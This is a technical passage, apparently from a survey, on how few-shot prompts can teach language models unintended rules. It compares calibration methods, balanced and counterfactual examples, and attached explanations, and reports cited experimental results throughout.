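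Reversing the scores would not recover the topic rule, though. Multiplying the scores in the table by −1 gives the right topic answers on the two middle rows, but the favourable film review now gets 0 and the unfavourable restaurant review gets 1, which contradicts the examples in the prompt. The reversed score still mostly records sentiment, and it contains too little information about topic for any rescaling to recover it.

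Label calibration suits problems caused by a model's bias toward some labels over others. Ahmad and colleagues found that their video-question judge accepted too many answers after seeing mostly Yes examples. They attribute this to the judge's prior probabilities for "Yes" and "No" and identify calibration methods as the remedy. Feature bias has a different source, and Si and colleagues still found strong feature preferences in GPT-3 after correcting for label bias.

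### Reference points that change with the query

The argument fails if $c$ differs from one query to the next, because subtracting different amounts from different inputs can reorder them. The query version of PMI subtracts a different amount for each query. Suppose the model in the table, shown no examples, already gives favourable reviews a log-odds of 2.5 and unfavourable ones −1.5, whatever their topic. Subtracting these leaves 0.5 for both kinds of film review and −0.5 for both kinds of restaurant review. The predictions now depend on topic, because the subtraction removed the model's prior judgement of sentiment and left the small contribution of the examples.

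This requires the model to lean towards sentiment before it sees any examples. Labels such as "positive" and "negative" could produce that lean, but "1" and "0" give the model little reason to connect either label with sentiment. The user also can't choose which rule the subtraction favours. It removes what the model would have predicted for the query without examples, and that prediction is useful for most classification tasks. If the writer had intended sentiment, the same subtraction would have favoured the wrong rule. None of the PMI experiments covered here used prompts whose examples fit two rules, so the reordering in this example is possible, but nobody has shown it on the film prompt.

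Surprise calibration also changes from query to query when the examples do. Its adjustment depends on the examples, not the query, so with one fixed set it is a constant like the others.

### Calibrating against what the examples' words mean

In-context calibration has the most ambitious aim of these methods. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, wanted models to learn the relation between inputs and labels instead of relying on what they already associate with the words in the examples. They call this reliance the demonstration shortcut.

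The shortcut appeared in a test of GPT-J on a four-topic news task. Several sets of examples had the same labels in the same order, but the wording of all the articles in each set leaned towards one topic. On 100 test articles divided equally among the topics, switching from business-flavoured to technology-flavoured examples lowered the average probability of "business" from 0.34 to 0.27 and raised that of "technology" from 0.19 to 0.28. Neither the mix of labels nor their order can explain the change.

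The correction estimates this pull from the examples themselves:

1. Take one example out of the prompt, put its text in the place of the query, and record the model's label probabilities given the remaining examples.
2. Do the same with the words of that text in random order, which keeps their associations but destroys the sentence.
3. Average the two results, and repeat for every example.
4. Divide the label probabilities for each real query by the overall average.

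Jang and colleagues tested this on 27 datasets with eight examples per prompt, first with the usual labels and then with arbitrary strings of digits. Such strings have no meaning of their own, so the model has to learn what they stand for from the examples. The figures are average macro-F1 for GPT-J.

| Reference point | Usual labels | Digit strings as labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.40 |
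| Shuffled examples replaced by "N/A" | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Shuffled examples replaced by random test-set words | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Shuffled examples only | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Intact examples only | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Both, averaged | 0.60 | 0.49 |

These gains are sizeable, and the method also helped models from the OPT and Llama 2 families. It is less clear whether it made the models learn the mapping better. Step 4 divides every query's scores by the same numbers, so this method too only moves the threshold between labels, using the examples' text to set it. A gain on the digit strings means that GPT-J's scores already contained some information about the new labels, which a bias towards certain strings was hiding.

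The film prompt shows how the method can fall short of its aim. Suppose that leaving one example out hardly changes the scores in the earlier table. The favourable film examples then give label 1 a probability of 0.95, and the unfavourable restaurant examples give it 0.12. The average is 0.54, so $c$ is 0.14. None of the four answers changes, and topic accuracy stays at 0. Jang and colleagues measured performance on ordinary test sets, where this kind of bias towards one rule would not show up.

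### Collapse and position effects in 2026

Guo and Yuan's experiment gives the most detailed account of which label biases calibration can repair. Three of their five models were diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The table shows how many label collapses each method repaired in prompts with eight examples. A collapse counts as repaired if the labels became balanced again.

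| Correction | Collapses repaired |
|---|---|
| Contextual | 16 of 45 |
| Domain-context | 16 of 45 |
| PMI, query version | 4 of 45 |
| Batch | 45 of 45 |
| Whole-label scoring with length normalization | 0 of 15 tested |

Contextual calibration repaired 6 of the 26 collapses in diffusion models and 10 of the 19 in the two ordinary models. It also disrupted 2 of the 41 conditions that had not collapsed, and PMI disrupted 5.

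Batch calibration's perfect score is limited evidence of success because subtracting the average pushes the scores towards an even split almost automatically, even when they are unrelated to the input. Accuracy is a harder test, and it recovered in 36 of the 45 cases. In the other nine, the centred scores carried no information about the query, so changing the threshold could not recover accuracy.

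The results depended heavily on the label words. When the labels for film-review sentences were "positive" and "negative", four of the five models collapsed towards "positive", and contextual calibration brought all four close to balance. When the labels for the same kind of sentences were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" every time, and three still did after calibration. With "true" and "false", calibration repaired none of the collapsed models.

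Guo and Yuan trace the difference to how much of the model's lean toward one label appears on a content-free input. For each of the 38 most severe collapses, they divided the lean on content-free inputs by the average lean on real queries. Contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 collapses with a ratio below 0.55, and four of the five with a ratio of 0.8 or above. The part of the lean that content-free inputs miss can come from the examples. With the labels "positive" and "negative", calibration repaired one diffusion model with up to 16 examples, but with 24 the model again answered "positive" every time.

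The results above use scores from a single pass, but a diffusion model writes its answer over several, so Guo and Yuan also applied the contextual correction at each step. This repaired 4 of 96 conditions, though some of the 96 had needed no repair. In one case it pushed a balanced model from 59.5% "safe" answers to 22.5%.

In ordinal classification, where the labels form a scale, the layout of the prompt can also change a model's answers. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* tested ten commercial and open models on film reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive. The experiments changed only the numbering of the grades, the order of the 25 examples, or whether the examples came before or after the review. Each kind of change altered some of every model's answers. The share of altered answers ranged from 8.5%, for GPT-5.4 when the numbering was reversed,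 to 61.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the examples moved to the other side of the review.

On Qwen3-8B, averaged over five datasets, contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised by 3.3 points the share of answers that changed when the numbering was reversed. This is probably because reversing the numbers changes the scores of some reviews more than others, and a correction measured once for each numbering can only cancel the part of the change that all reviews share. Having the model make comparisons instead of grading each review on its own cut the share of changed answers by 18.1 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

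Calibration also has mixed results outside benchmark tasks. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to decide whether short stretches of computer logs showed a fault. The models often gave the same answer for nearly every stretch. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently made the answers more balanced across the three kinds of prompt they compared.

### Access to probabilities and a fixed list of labels

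Contextual calibration and its successors need label probabilities, so they don't work with a service that returns only text. Even when a service returns probabilities, those at the first position after the prompt may not be the ones that decide the label. This was true of most models in the ordinal tests because they generated hidden tokens beyond the single visible character of the answer, even with reasoning switched off.

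Patel and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their main benchmark has the model write a structured report with a verdict, a cause and a suggested repair, so they had to run a separate experiment on next-token probabilities to try calibration. Scores from that experiment may not match the verdicts in the written reports.

The user also has to list the possible answers beforehand. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) used a benchmark of twelve tasks in which a model must copy text or infer a rule from examples. They could run contextual calibration and the domain version of PMI on only two of the tasks, or 400 of the 2,040 samples, because both methods need single-token labels. In most of the other tasks, the answers were strings that could not be listed in advance.

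## Counterfactual and deliberately varied examples

Calibration corrects the model's output scores without changing the prompt. A writer can also change the examples so that they no longer fit the unwanted rule. Advice to "use diverse examples" covers three techniques. Balancing makes the feature that rule relies on occur equally often with each label. A counterfactual pair is a text and a lightly edited copy, where the edit either flips the label or changes that feature and keeps the label the same. General diversity means varying the content, order and format of the examples without targeting a particular rule.

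### Three versions of the film and restaurant prompt

Suppose the writer wants the model to label reviews by sentiment and has room for sixteen examples. To balance them, the writer replaces half of the original reviews with the two missing kinds.

| Kind of review | Original prompt | Balanced prompt | Label if sentiment is intended | Label if topic is intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, film | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
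| Unfavourable, restaurant | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Favourable, restaurant | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, film | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With the sentiment labels, the film reviews and the restaurant reviews each have four 1s and four 0s, so topic no longer predicts the label. A writer who wanted the model to classify by topic could use the same sixteen reviews with the labels in the last column.

To build counterfactual pairs, the writer takes one review and changes as little as possible.

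| Text | What the edit changes | Label by sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| A superb film, and the two hours flew by. | (original) | 1 |
| A dreadful film, and the two hours dragged on. | Sentiment | 0 |
| A superb restaurant, and the two hours flew by. | Topic | 1 |

Both edited texts are disambiguating examples, because each belongs to one of the missing kinds. Unlike a separately collected review, the first edit has the same topic, punctuation, sentence structure and number of words as the original, but a different label. A rule that depends only on features the edit left unchanged must give the edit and the original the same label, so it cannot fit the pair. One pair can therefore exclude many rules, including some the writer never thought of. It does not exclude rules about the edited words, such as "answer 0 if the text contains *dreadful*".

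A generally diverse set of examples would include comedies and documentaries, cafés and expensive restaurants, and long and short reviews by several writers, in shuffled order. This guards against rules based on length, style or position, but the model can still learn to label by topic if every film review is favourable and every restaurant review unfavourable. Order can teach a wrong rule even in a balanced prompt. If the writer puts each original next to a copy edited to flip its label, the labels can run 1, 0, 1, 0, and the rule "give the opposite of the last answer" then fits every example after the first.

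### Why more examples do not replace chosen ones

In the earlier calculation for random examples, the four kinds of review were equally common, so the rival rule disagreed with the intended one on half of all inputs. In natural data, a rule based on a misleading feature usually agrees with the intended rule far more often. If the two agree on a share $a$ of inputs, the rival rule fits all of $n$ random examples with probability $a^n$. With 90% agreement and sixteen examples, this probability is $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%.

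| Agreement with the intended rule | 4 random examples | 16 random examples | 64 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.002% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

If the intended rule and an unwanted rule agree on 90% of inputs, it takes 29 random examples to have less than a 5% chance that every example fits both rules. At 99% agreement, it takes 299. A single example chosen because the two rules disagree on it is enough to contradict the unwanted rule.

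There is usually more than one unwanted rule, though. If there are ten, and each independently agrees with the intended rule on 90% of inputs, the chance that at least one fits all sixteen random examples is 87%. The writer can choose examples that contradict an unwanted rule only if they have thought of that rule. For the rest, they have to rely on varied examples and on counterfactual pairs, which exclude some rules the writer didn't suspect.

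Random selection is even less likely to rule out a wrong rule when a prompt has only the three to five examples that Anthropic has recommended. A wrong rule that agrees with the intended one 90% of the time has a 73% chance of fitting three random examples and a 59% chance of fitting five. The prompt writer therefore has to choose examples deliberately to get the variety that Anthropic's guide also recommends.

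### Contradiction and correlation

The survival calculation eliminates a rule once one example contradicts it, but a model may keep using a feature as long as the feature still correlates with the label.

In the original film prompt, the correlation between topic and label is 1. Replacing one favourable film review with a favourable restaurant review labelled 1 contradicts the topic rule but lowers the correlation only to 0.88. Also replacing one unfavourable restaurant review with an unfavourable film review lowers it to 0.75. It reaches zero only in the balanced prompt. One disambiguating example is therefore enough if the learner rejects any rule that an example contradicts, but a learner that weighs correlations needs the balanced prompt.

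*Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest analysis of a learner that weighs correlations, though it studies predictors other than language models. These predictors read a table of labelled examples and then predict a number for a new row. In the paper's example, a hospital's measurements mix a patient's true health signal with an artefact of the hospital's equipment. The artefact does not affect recovery, but it correlates with recovery within that hospital because patient demographics influence both.

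They work out the consequence for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. If both signals have variance 1 and do not correlate with each other, the weight on the artefact is

$$w_S = \frac{\alpha \rho_S}{\alpha^2 + \lambda},$$

where $\rho_S$ is the covariance between the artefact and the outcome in the examples, $\alpha$ is how strongly the artefact shows up in the measurements, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. A larger penalty shrinks the weight but never makes it zero. More examples from the same hospital only estimate $\rho_S$ more precisely. The weight disappears only if $\rho_S$ does, which is what balancing achieves.

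Simulations supported this. Vlontzos and colleagues measured how far changing the artefact moved predictions, divided by how far changing the health signal moved them. When the artefact was strong, going from 16 to 512 examples raised this ratio from 2.00 to 3.48 for ridge regression. More examples also raised it from 3.14 to 4.95 for TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained to make predictions from tables in its context. When the artefact was weak, the ratio fell as examples were added, so more examples strengthened whichever signal was dominant.

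They then changed the 64 examples in the context. One method took equal numbers of rows from each hospital. Another added a copy of every row, with the artefact replaced by one from a different hospital and the outcome unchanged. This is the tabular version of changing "film" to "restaurant" and keeping the label.

| Examples in the context | Ridge: artefact ratio | Ridge: error at new sites | TabPFN: artefact ratio | TabPFN: error at new sites |
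|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows from all sites | 3.560 | 5.146 | 5.777 | 3.486 |
| Equal numbers per site | 1.272 | 3.449 | 2.170 | 3.176 |
| Added copies with swapped artefact | 0.926 | 3.387 | 0.067 | 3.539 |

Swapping almost eliminated TabPFN's use of the artefact but did not reduce its error at new sites. A third method, for ridge regression, added copies containing only the health signal. The original rows still carried the artefact, and the model came to depend on it more, with the ratio rising from 3.560 to 3.998, but the error fell to 3.796. A model's error and its dependence on the wrong feature therefore need not fall together.

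The swap did worse on real pancreas cell data from five sequencing technologies, to which the researchers had added an artificial link between artefact and outcome. The ratio fell from 3.42 to 0.38, but the error rose from 1.74 to 9.12. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute this to swapped rows that don't resemble data from any real technology. Careless text edits carry the same risk. Changing "film" to "restaurant" in "the second act of the film drags" produces a review that nobody would write, and the model may learn something from its oddness.

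A related experiment on images has limited bearing on prompts. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer from scratch to tell land birds from water birds. The background matched the bird in 90% of the examples, so 512 examples contained about fifty mismatches. On the kind of image it handled worst, the model did no better with 512 examples than with two, mainly because it had memorised the task in its weights and ignored the context. When Harutyunyan and colleagues scrambled the inputs to force it to use the context, the gap between the common and rare combinations of bird and background shrank to about 5 points.

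### Tests of counterfactual pairs

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested label-flipping pairs on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in *Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning*. They used texts that people had already edited, such as a film review changed from "I like this movie" to "I hate this movie". The examples came from IMDb film reviews or from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The test texts came from these collections and others, 500 from each. The table gives accuracy (%) with random examples and then with label-flipping pairs.

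| Test texts | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (same source) | 93.4 → 93.4 | 95.6 → 95.4 | 95.6 → 95.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 → 94.0 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 91.0 → 94.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 86.8 → 90.0 | 86.6 → 91.4 | 85.4 → 90.8 |
| SNLI (same source) | 74.5 → 73.3 | 76.5 → 75.6 | 74.4 → 77.2 |
| MNLI, matched | 69.5 → 73.0 | 70.9 → 73.3 | 70.3 → 72.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.8 → 74.7 | 73.9 → 74.0 | 73.7 → 75.5 |

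Pairs made no difference on IMDb, where the test reviews resembled the examples and a rule tied to films would still work. They helped on reviews of other things, by up to 5.4 points on Amazon. With 500 test texts, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance, so most of the evidence comes from the Amazon results.

The random film reviews also became less useful on other datasets as their number grew. Accuracy on Yelp fell from 93.2% with four of them to 91.0% with twelve, while accuracy with pairs stayed at about 94%. Choosing the examples most similar to the query, a common practice, led to a larger drop on Yelp, from 90.4% with four examples to 83.8% with twelve. Fan and colleagues think similar examples lead the model to learn details of the dataset that don't carry over to others.

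A label-flipping pair always contains both labels, so part of the gain could come from balanced labels alone. In one comparison that suggests otherwise, choosing similar examples separately within each label class gave 84.4% on Amazon with twelve examples, slightly below random selection and 6.4 points below the pairs.

Fan and colleagues also asked the model to write the instruction that four examples illustrated, 100 times for each way of choosing the examples, and graded the results by hand. The bad instructions were either too narrow, such as a request to judge a "review of comedy", or too broad, such as a request for an "overall evaluation". Pairs led to clearly better instructions than random or similar examples did. The instruction a model writes may differ from the rule it applies when labeling a review, but the narrow instructions show how easily an incidental detail can get into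 the rule.

The paper acknowledges that editing by hand was expensive and could not feasibly be automated in 2023, and that pairs compare examples only one to one, not in larger groups. A current chat model can draft the edits, but someone still has to check that each one flipped the label.

Another set of results from 2023 looks stronger than it is. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sixteen random examples, either alone or with a minimally edited copy of the test input and that copy's correct label. The extra example raised accuracy on four yes/no grammar tasks as follows.

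| Question about the sentence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the main verb in the progressive form? | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| Does it contain an adjective? | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 1.00 |
| Is it an example of control (a grammatical construction)? | 0.52 → 0.84 | 0.54 → 0.87 |
| Does it contain an irregular past-tense verb? | 0.56 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.94 |

On sentence-pair tasks derived from SNLI, the extra example added 2 to 4 points for GPT-3.5 and nothing for GPT-4.

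In the grammar tasks, the edited copy always had the opposite label to the test input. A model could get every answer right by finding the most similar example and giving the other label, without being able to identify adjectives. With the edited copy as its only example, GPT-3.5 scored 100% on the adjective question, against 55% with no examples and 81% with sixteen random ones. This shortcut would produce that score, but so would applying the grammatical rule correctly. Prompt writers cannot use the method because it requires an edited and labelled copy of every future query. The results do rule out the concern that a near-copy with a different label would lead the models to repeat its label.

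### How much accidental patterns matter

This effort is worthwhile only if patterns in the examples mislead models. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) concluded in *Mind the instructions* that such patterns were a minor problem. They compared RoBERTa, an older language model trained further on each task, with LLaMA and Alpaca models of 7 to 65 billion parameters that received a few examples in the prompt. The examples came from well-known datasets with accidental regularities, and the test questions came either from the same datasets or from adversarial ones without those regularities. RoBERTa did much worse on the adversarial questions. The prompted models scored lower overall, but their scores dropped less on the adversarial questions.

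Adversarial questions may be harder, so Weber and colleagues ran a second comparison that kept the test questions adversarial and changed only the source of the examples. The source had a small effect on the prompted models.

This result covers ordinary samples, not skewed ones. A pattern that is only a tendency across thousands of training texts may barely appear in a handful of them. The prompts also explained the task in words and had balanced labels. A model that made little use of the examples would score about the same whichever dataset they came from, so the result doesn't show whether a model resisted bad patterns or largely ignored the examples.

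When researchers built a pattern into the examples, models followed it. A 2023 test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. Each prompt had sixteen examples, of which eight shared a grammatical construction and one label, and eight were ordinary sentence pairs with the other label. One construction puts a clause under a verb like "knew" or "believed". "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't imply that the tourists shouted. Each construction had 2,000 test pairs that all contained it, and the second sentence followed from the first in half of them. A model that tied the construction to a label would give the same answer every time and score 50%.

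When the examples used this construction and were all labelled "does not follow", GPT-4's answers became completely one-sided. Examples with passive sentences also misled both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although both models had answered almost all such pairs correctly without examples. Other constructions did little harm, and some skewed examples helped. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4.

Length can mislead a model in the same way. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested open models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven two-label datasets. They drew the examples from opposite extremes of length, for instance the eight shortest texts with one label and the eight longest with the other. They sorted the test texts into six groups by length and found that the models did worse on texts whose length did not match that of the examples with the same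 label.

The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and tended to grow up to 32, the largest number tested, even though the length gap between the classes shrank as examples were added. On HANS, an average difference of about three words was enough to produce the bias. In one family of models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, model size had no consistent effect.

Schoch and Ji also tried to remove an existing length bias. They fine-tuned a model on 200 examples that paired one label with short texts and the other with long ones. Sixteen randomly chosen examples in the prompt counteracted the bias, but sixteen with the opposite pairing taught the model the opposite bias. The film prompt could have the same problem. If the writer replaced every example with favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews, the prompt would exclude "film means 1" but support "restaurant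 means 1" just as strongly. To show that topic does not matter, the prompt needs favourable and unfavourable reviews of both films and restaurants.

### Examples that contradict what a model learned in training

The unwanted rule can also come from the model's training instead of the examples. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often answer "2" when shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs are visible. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested whether examples could correct this. They edited images so that the expected answer was wrong, and compared these with ordinary images for which it was right. The five tasks were counting legs and identifying colours, sign shapes, the direction an object faces and its position relative to another object.

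The prompts had 0 to 32 examples, balanced across answers and, where possible, between edited and ordinary images. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from 0 to 16 examples for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

| Task | 32bn, edited images | 32bn, ordinary images | 235bn, edited images | 235bn, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
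| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

Nearly all the gain came on the edited images, which suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, since learning the format should have raised scores about equally on both kinds of image. In leg counting, sixteen examples made both models rely less on what an animal normally looks like, and both lost 6 to 7 points on images where that knowledge was right. Models of about 30 billion weights from four other families also gained from examples, by 11.5 to 30.3 points on the two kinds of image together. Smaller Qwen3-VL models gained less, and the 8-billion-weight version lost 11.5 points on edited images in the direction task.

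The models' attention patterns fit this explanation. With sixteen examples, the models attended less to the parts of an image associated with the expected answer and more to the parts showing the correct one. Blocking the parts associated with the expected answer, without giving any examples, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on leg counting by 14.2 points.

Examples did not reliably help when the model lacked the underlying skill. On 450 pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no animals to suggest an answer, the effect varied with the number of shapes, and accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes was lower than with no examples.

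The main comparison is between mixed examples and no examples, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the edited images, which contradicted expectation, and how much any sixteen examples of the task would have produced.

### A wrong example and a pattern in the answers

Contradicting examples only help if their labels are right. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, measured the effect of one wrong example. Models had to work out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for in one task, and learn invented words for real things, such as "blimontar glemorax" for a red hat, in the other. No model could do either task without examples. The researchers then changed one answer to fit a different rule, such as multiplication when all the others used addition.

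This lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. The size of the drop depended on the position of the wrong example, although every example carried the same amount of information.

On the arithmetic task, when the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the wrong example's rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The other seven examples in the prompt all fitted a different rule. The models tested had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and it is unclear whether much larger models would do the same.

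Counterfactual editing makes such mistakes easy because the edited texts are often close to the boundary between labels. A writer might change "superb" to "passable" and label the review 0, though some readers would still call it favourable. The example then supports a different rule from the intended one. The mistake may also go unnoticed in a balanced prompt, which is supposed to include every kind of review with its own label.

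The sequence of answers can also suggest a rule. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a few worked sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, then a new sum whose answer was 8. A model that continues the sequence outputs 4. In another test, all the examples had the same answer and the new question had a different one.

The tests used versions of OLMo 3, an open model family, saved at many points during pre-training, the stage before a model learns to follow instructions. The 7-billion-weight version tended to copy the pattern, and on one letter-counting test it stayed near 0% throughout. The 32-billion-weight version did the task more often, but inconsistently. On the test with successive answers, it scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was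 stable over pre-training, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

Because these are unfinished models, the swings are weak evidence of how often a released chat model copies answers. They do show that a model capable of the task can still follow the pattern of the answers instead. Shuffling the examples and mixing their answers removes that pattern without any drawback. This matters most in short prompts, where three answers in a row can easily form a sequence by accident.

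## Explanations attached to the examples

Balanced and counterfactual examples exclude an unwanted rule by adding inputs on which it fails. A writer can also keep the inputs and labels unchanged and add a reason to each example. The table shows two versions of the film and restaurant prompt with reasons added, one for labels meant to mark sentiment and one for labels meant to mark topic.

| Review | Explanation if sentiment is intended | Explanation if topic is intended | Label |
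|---|---|---|---|
| The film was a delight from start to finish. | The review is favourable. | The review is about a film. | 1 |
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | The review is unfavourable. | The review is about a restaurant. | 0 |
| The pasta was perfect. | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |

The writer chooses one column of explanations, so each example consists of an input, an explanation and a label. The reviews and labels still fit both rules, so the model can identify the rule the writer means only from the explanations.

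Explanations in the examples name the feature that decides the label. They also lead the model to write its own explanation before it answers, because it continues the pattern of the examples. Naming the feature addresses the ambiguity directly. Writing out reasoning mostly helps with questions that take several steps, and it can raise accuracy even when only one rule fits the prompt. A gain in accuracy from explanations therefore does not by itself show that the model has switched to the intended rule.

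Putting the label before the explanation helps to separate the effect of the explanations in the examples from the effect of the model's own explanation. A language model that writes from left to right can base a label only on the text before it, so an explanation it writes after the label cannot affect its answer, but the explanations in the examples still can.

| Prompt | Examples name the feature | Model reasons before answering |
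|---|---|---|
| Examples only | No | No |
| Explanation after each label | Yes | No |
| Explanation before each label | Yes | Yes |
| Examples only, with a request to reason first | No | Yes |

When the explanation comes first, the model can go wrong in two places. Let $r$ be the explanation it writes. The probability of a label is then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid r, x, D).$$

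Suppose the writer intends the labels to mark sentiment, and that for the pasta review the model writes "The review is favourable" 90% of the time and "The review is about a restaurant" otherwise. If it answers 1 after the favourable explanation 95% of the time and after the restaurant explanation 5% of the time, the probability of the intended answer, 1, is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. But if the label hardly depends on the explanation, and those last two rates are 40% and 30%, the probability falls to 0.39. The model would then usually write that the review is favourable and answer 0.

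### Before or after the label

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested both orders on four models of the GPT-3 generation. OPT and the original GPT-3 had no instruction training, while OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. The first task, with 16 examples in the prompt, required combining two facts from a short made-up story, such as that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle. The second, with 6 examples, asked questions about two relevant paragraphs mixed with two misleading ones. The third, with 32 examples, asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives accuracy (%).

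| Model | Task | No explanations | After the label | Before the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Stories | 40.5 | 40.2 | 29.6 |
| OPT | Paragraphs | 49.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| OPT | Sentence pairs | 44.0 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | Stories | 49.5 | 51.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-3 | Paragraphs | 49.1 | 48.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-3 | Sentence pairs | 43.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | Stories | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
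| text-davinci-001 | Paragraphs | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| text-davinci-001 | Sentence pairs | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Stories | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | Paragraphs | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Sentence pairs | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

Explanations placed after the label, which leave the model no chance to reason before answering, raised accuracy in five of the twelve comparisons, and by more than 3 points in only two. Explanations before the label raised it in seven, but they lowered text-davinci-001's accuracy on the sentence pairs by 15 points. Only text-davinci-002 gained on every task when the explanation came first. On the stories it gained 9.1 points with explanations after the label and 14.9 with explanations before it, so most of the benefit there came from reading explanations. On its other two tasks, nearly all of the benefit came from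 writing the explanation before the answer. Ye and Durrett did not try to explain why this model differed, because OpenAI had not published how it was made.

These tasks were hard because of the reasoning they required. The questions already made clear what the model had to do, and Ye and Durrett designed the stories to have no accidental patterns. The results therefore show how explanations affect reasoning, but provide little evidence about whether explanations can steer a model from one rule to another.

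Ye and Durrett also checked whether the models' explanations were factual, meaning that they agreed with the text in the question, and consistent, meaning that the model's answer followed from them. On the stories, when text-davinci-001 answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. When it explained first, 72.8% were factual but only 64.8% were consistent. When the stronger text-davinci-002 explained first, it did better on both measures, with 91.6% factual and 85.2% consistent.

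False explanations were at least a useful warning of wrong answers. In the answer-first stories, text-davinci-001 was either right with a factual explanation or wrong with a false one in 89.6% of cases. Ye and Durrett used automatic estimates of whether explanations were factual to adjust the model's confidence, which improved its results on all three tasks. The check works because a reader can compare the explanation with the story. But the explanation "the review is about a restaurant" is true of the pasta review, so the same check would not reveal that the model had followed the wrong rule.

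### Who writes the explanations

Later experiments addressed accidental patterns more directly. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave five models examples from ordinary datasets and tested them on eight adversarial ones, in which patterns common in ordinary data lead to the wrong answer. One set, PISP, contains sentence pairs that break the usual link between certain surface patterns and labels. Another, PAWS, contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

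Each prompt had eight examples with explanations, and the model produced both an explanation and a label. He and colleagues modelled the method on prompts in which the reasoning comes before the answer, so it combines naming the feature with reasoning. They compared explanations written by people, by GPT-3.5 from an instruction alone, and by GPT-3.5 when it was also given one human-written explanation for each label. The table gives average accuracy (%) over all the test sets, including the two ordinary ones.

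| Model | No explanations | Human-written | GPT-3.5, instruction only | GPT-3.5, shown human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

Human-written explanations helped two models and hurt three. Explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing human examples helped all five, by 3.3 to 7.3 points. The gain was largest where surface patterns misled the models most. On PISP, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 51.2% without explanations, 59.3% with human ones and 75.5% with the best model-written ones. On PAWS, its score rose from 42.9% to 54.0%, still only slightly above chance.

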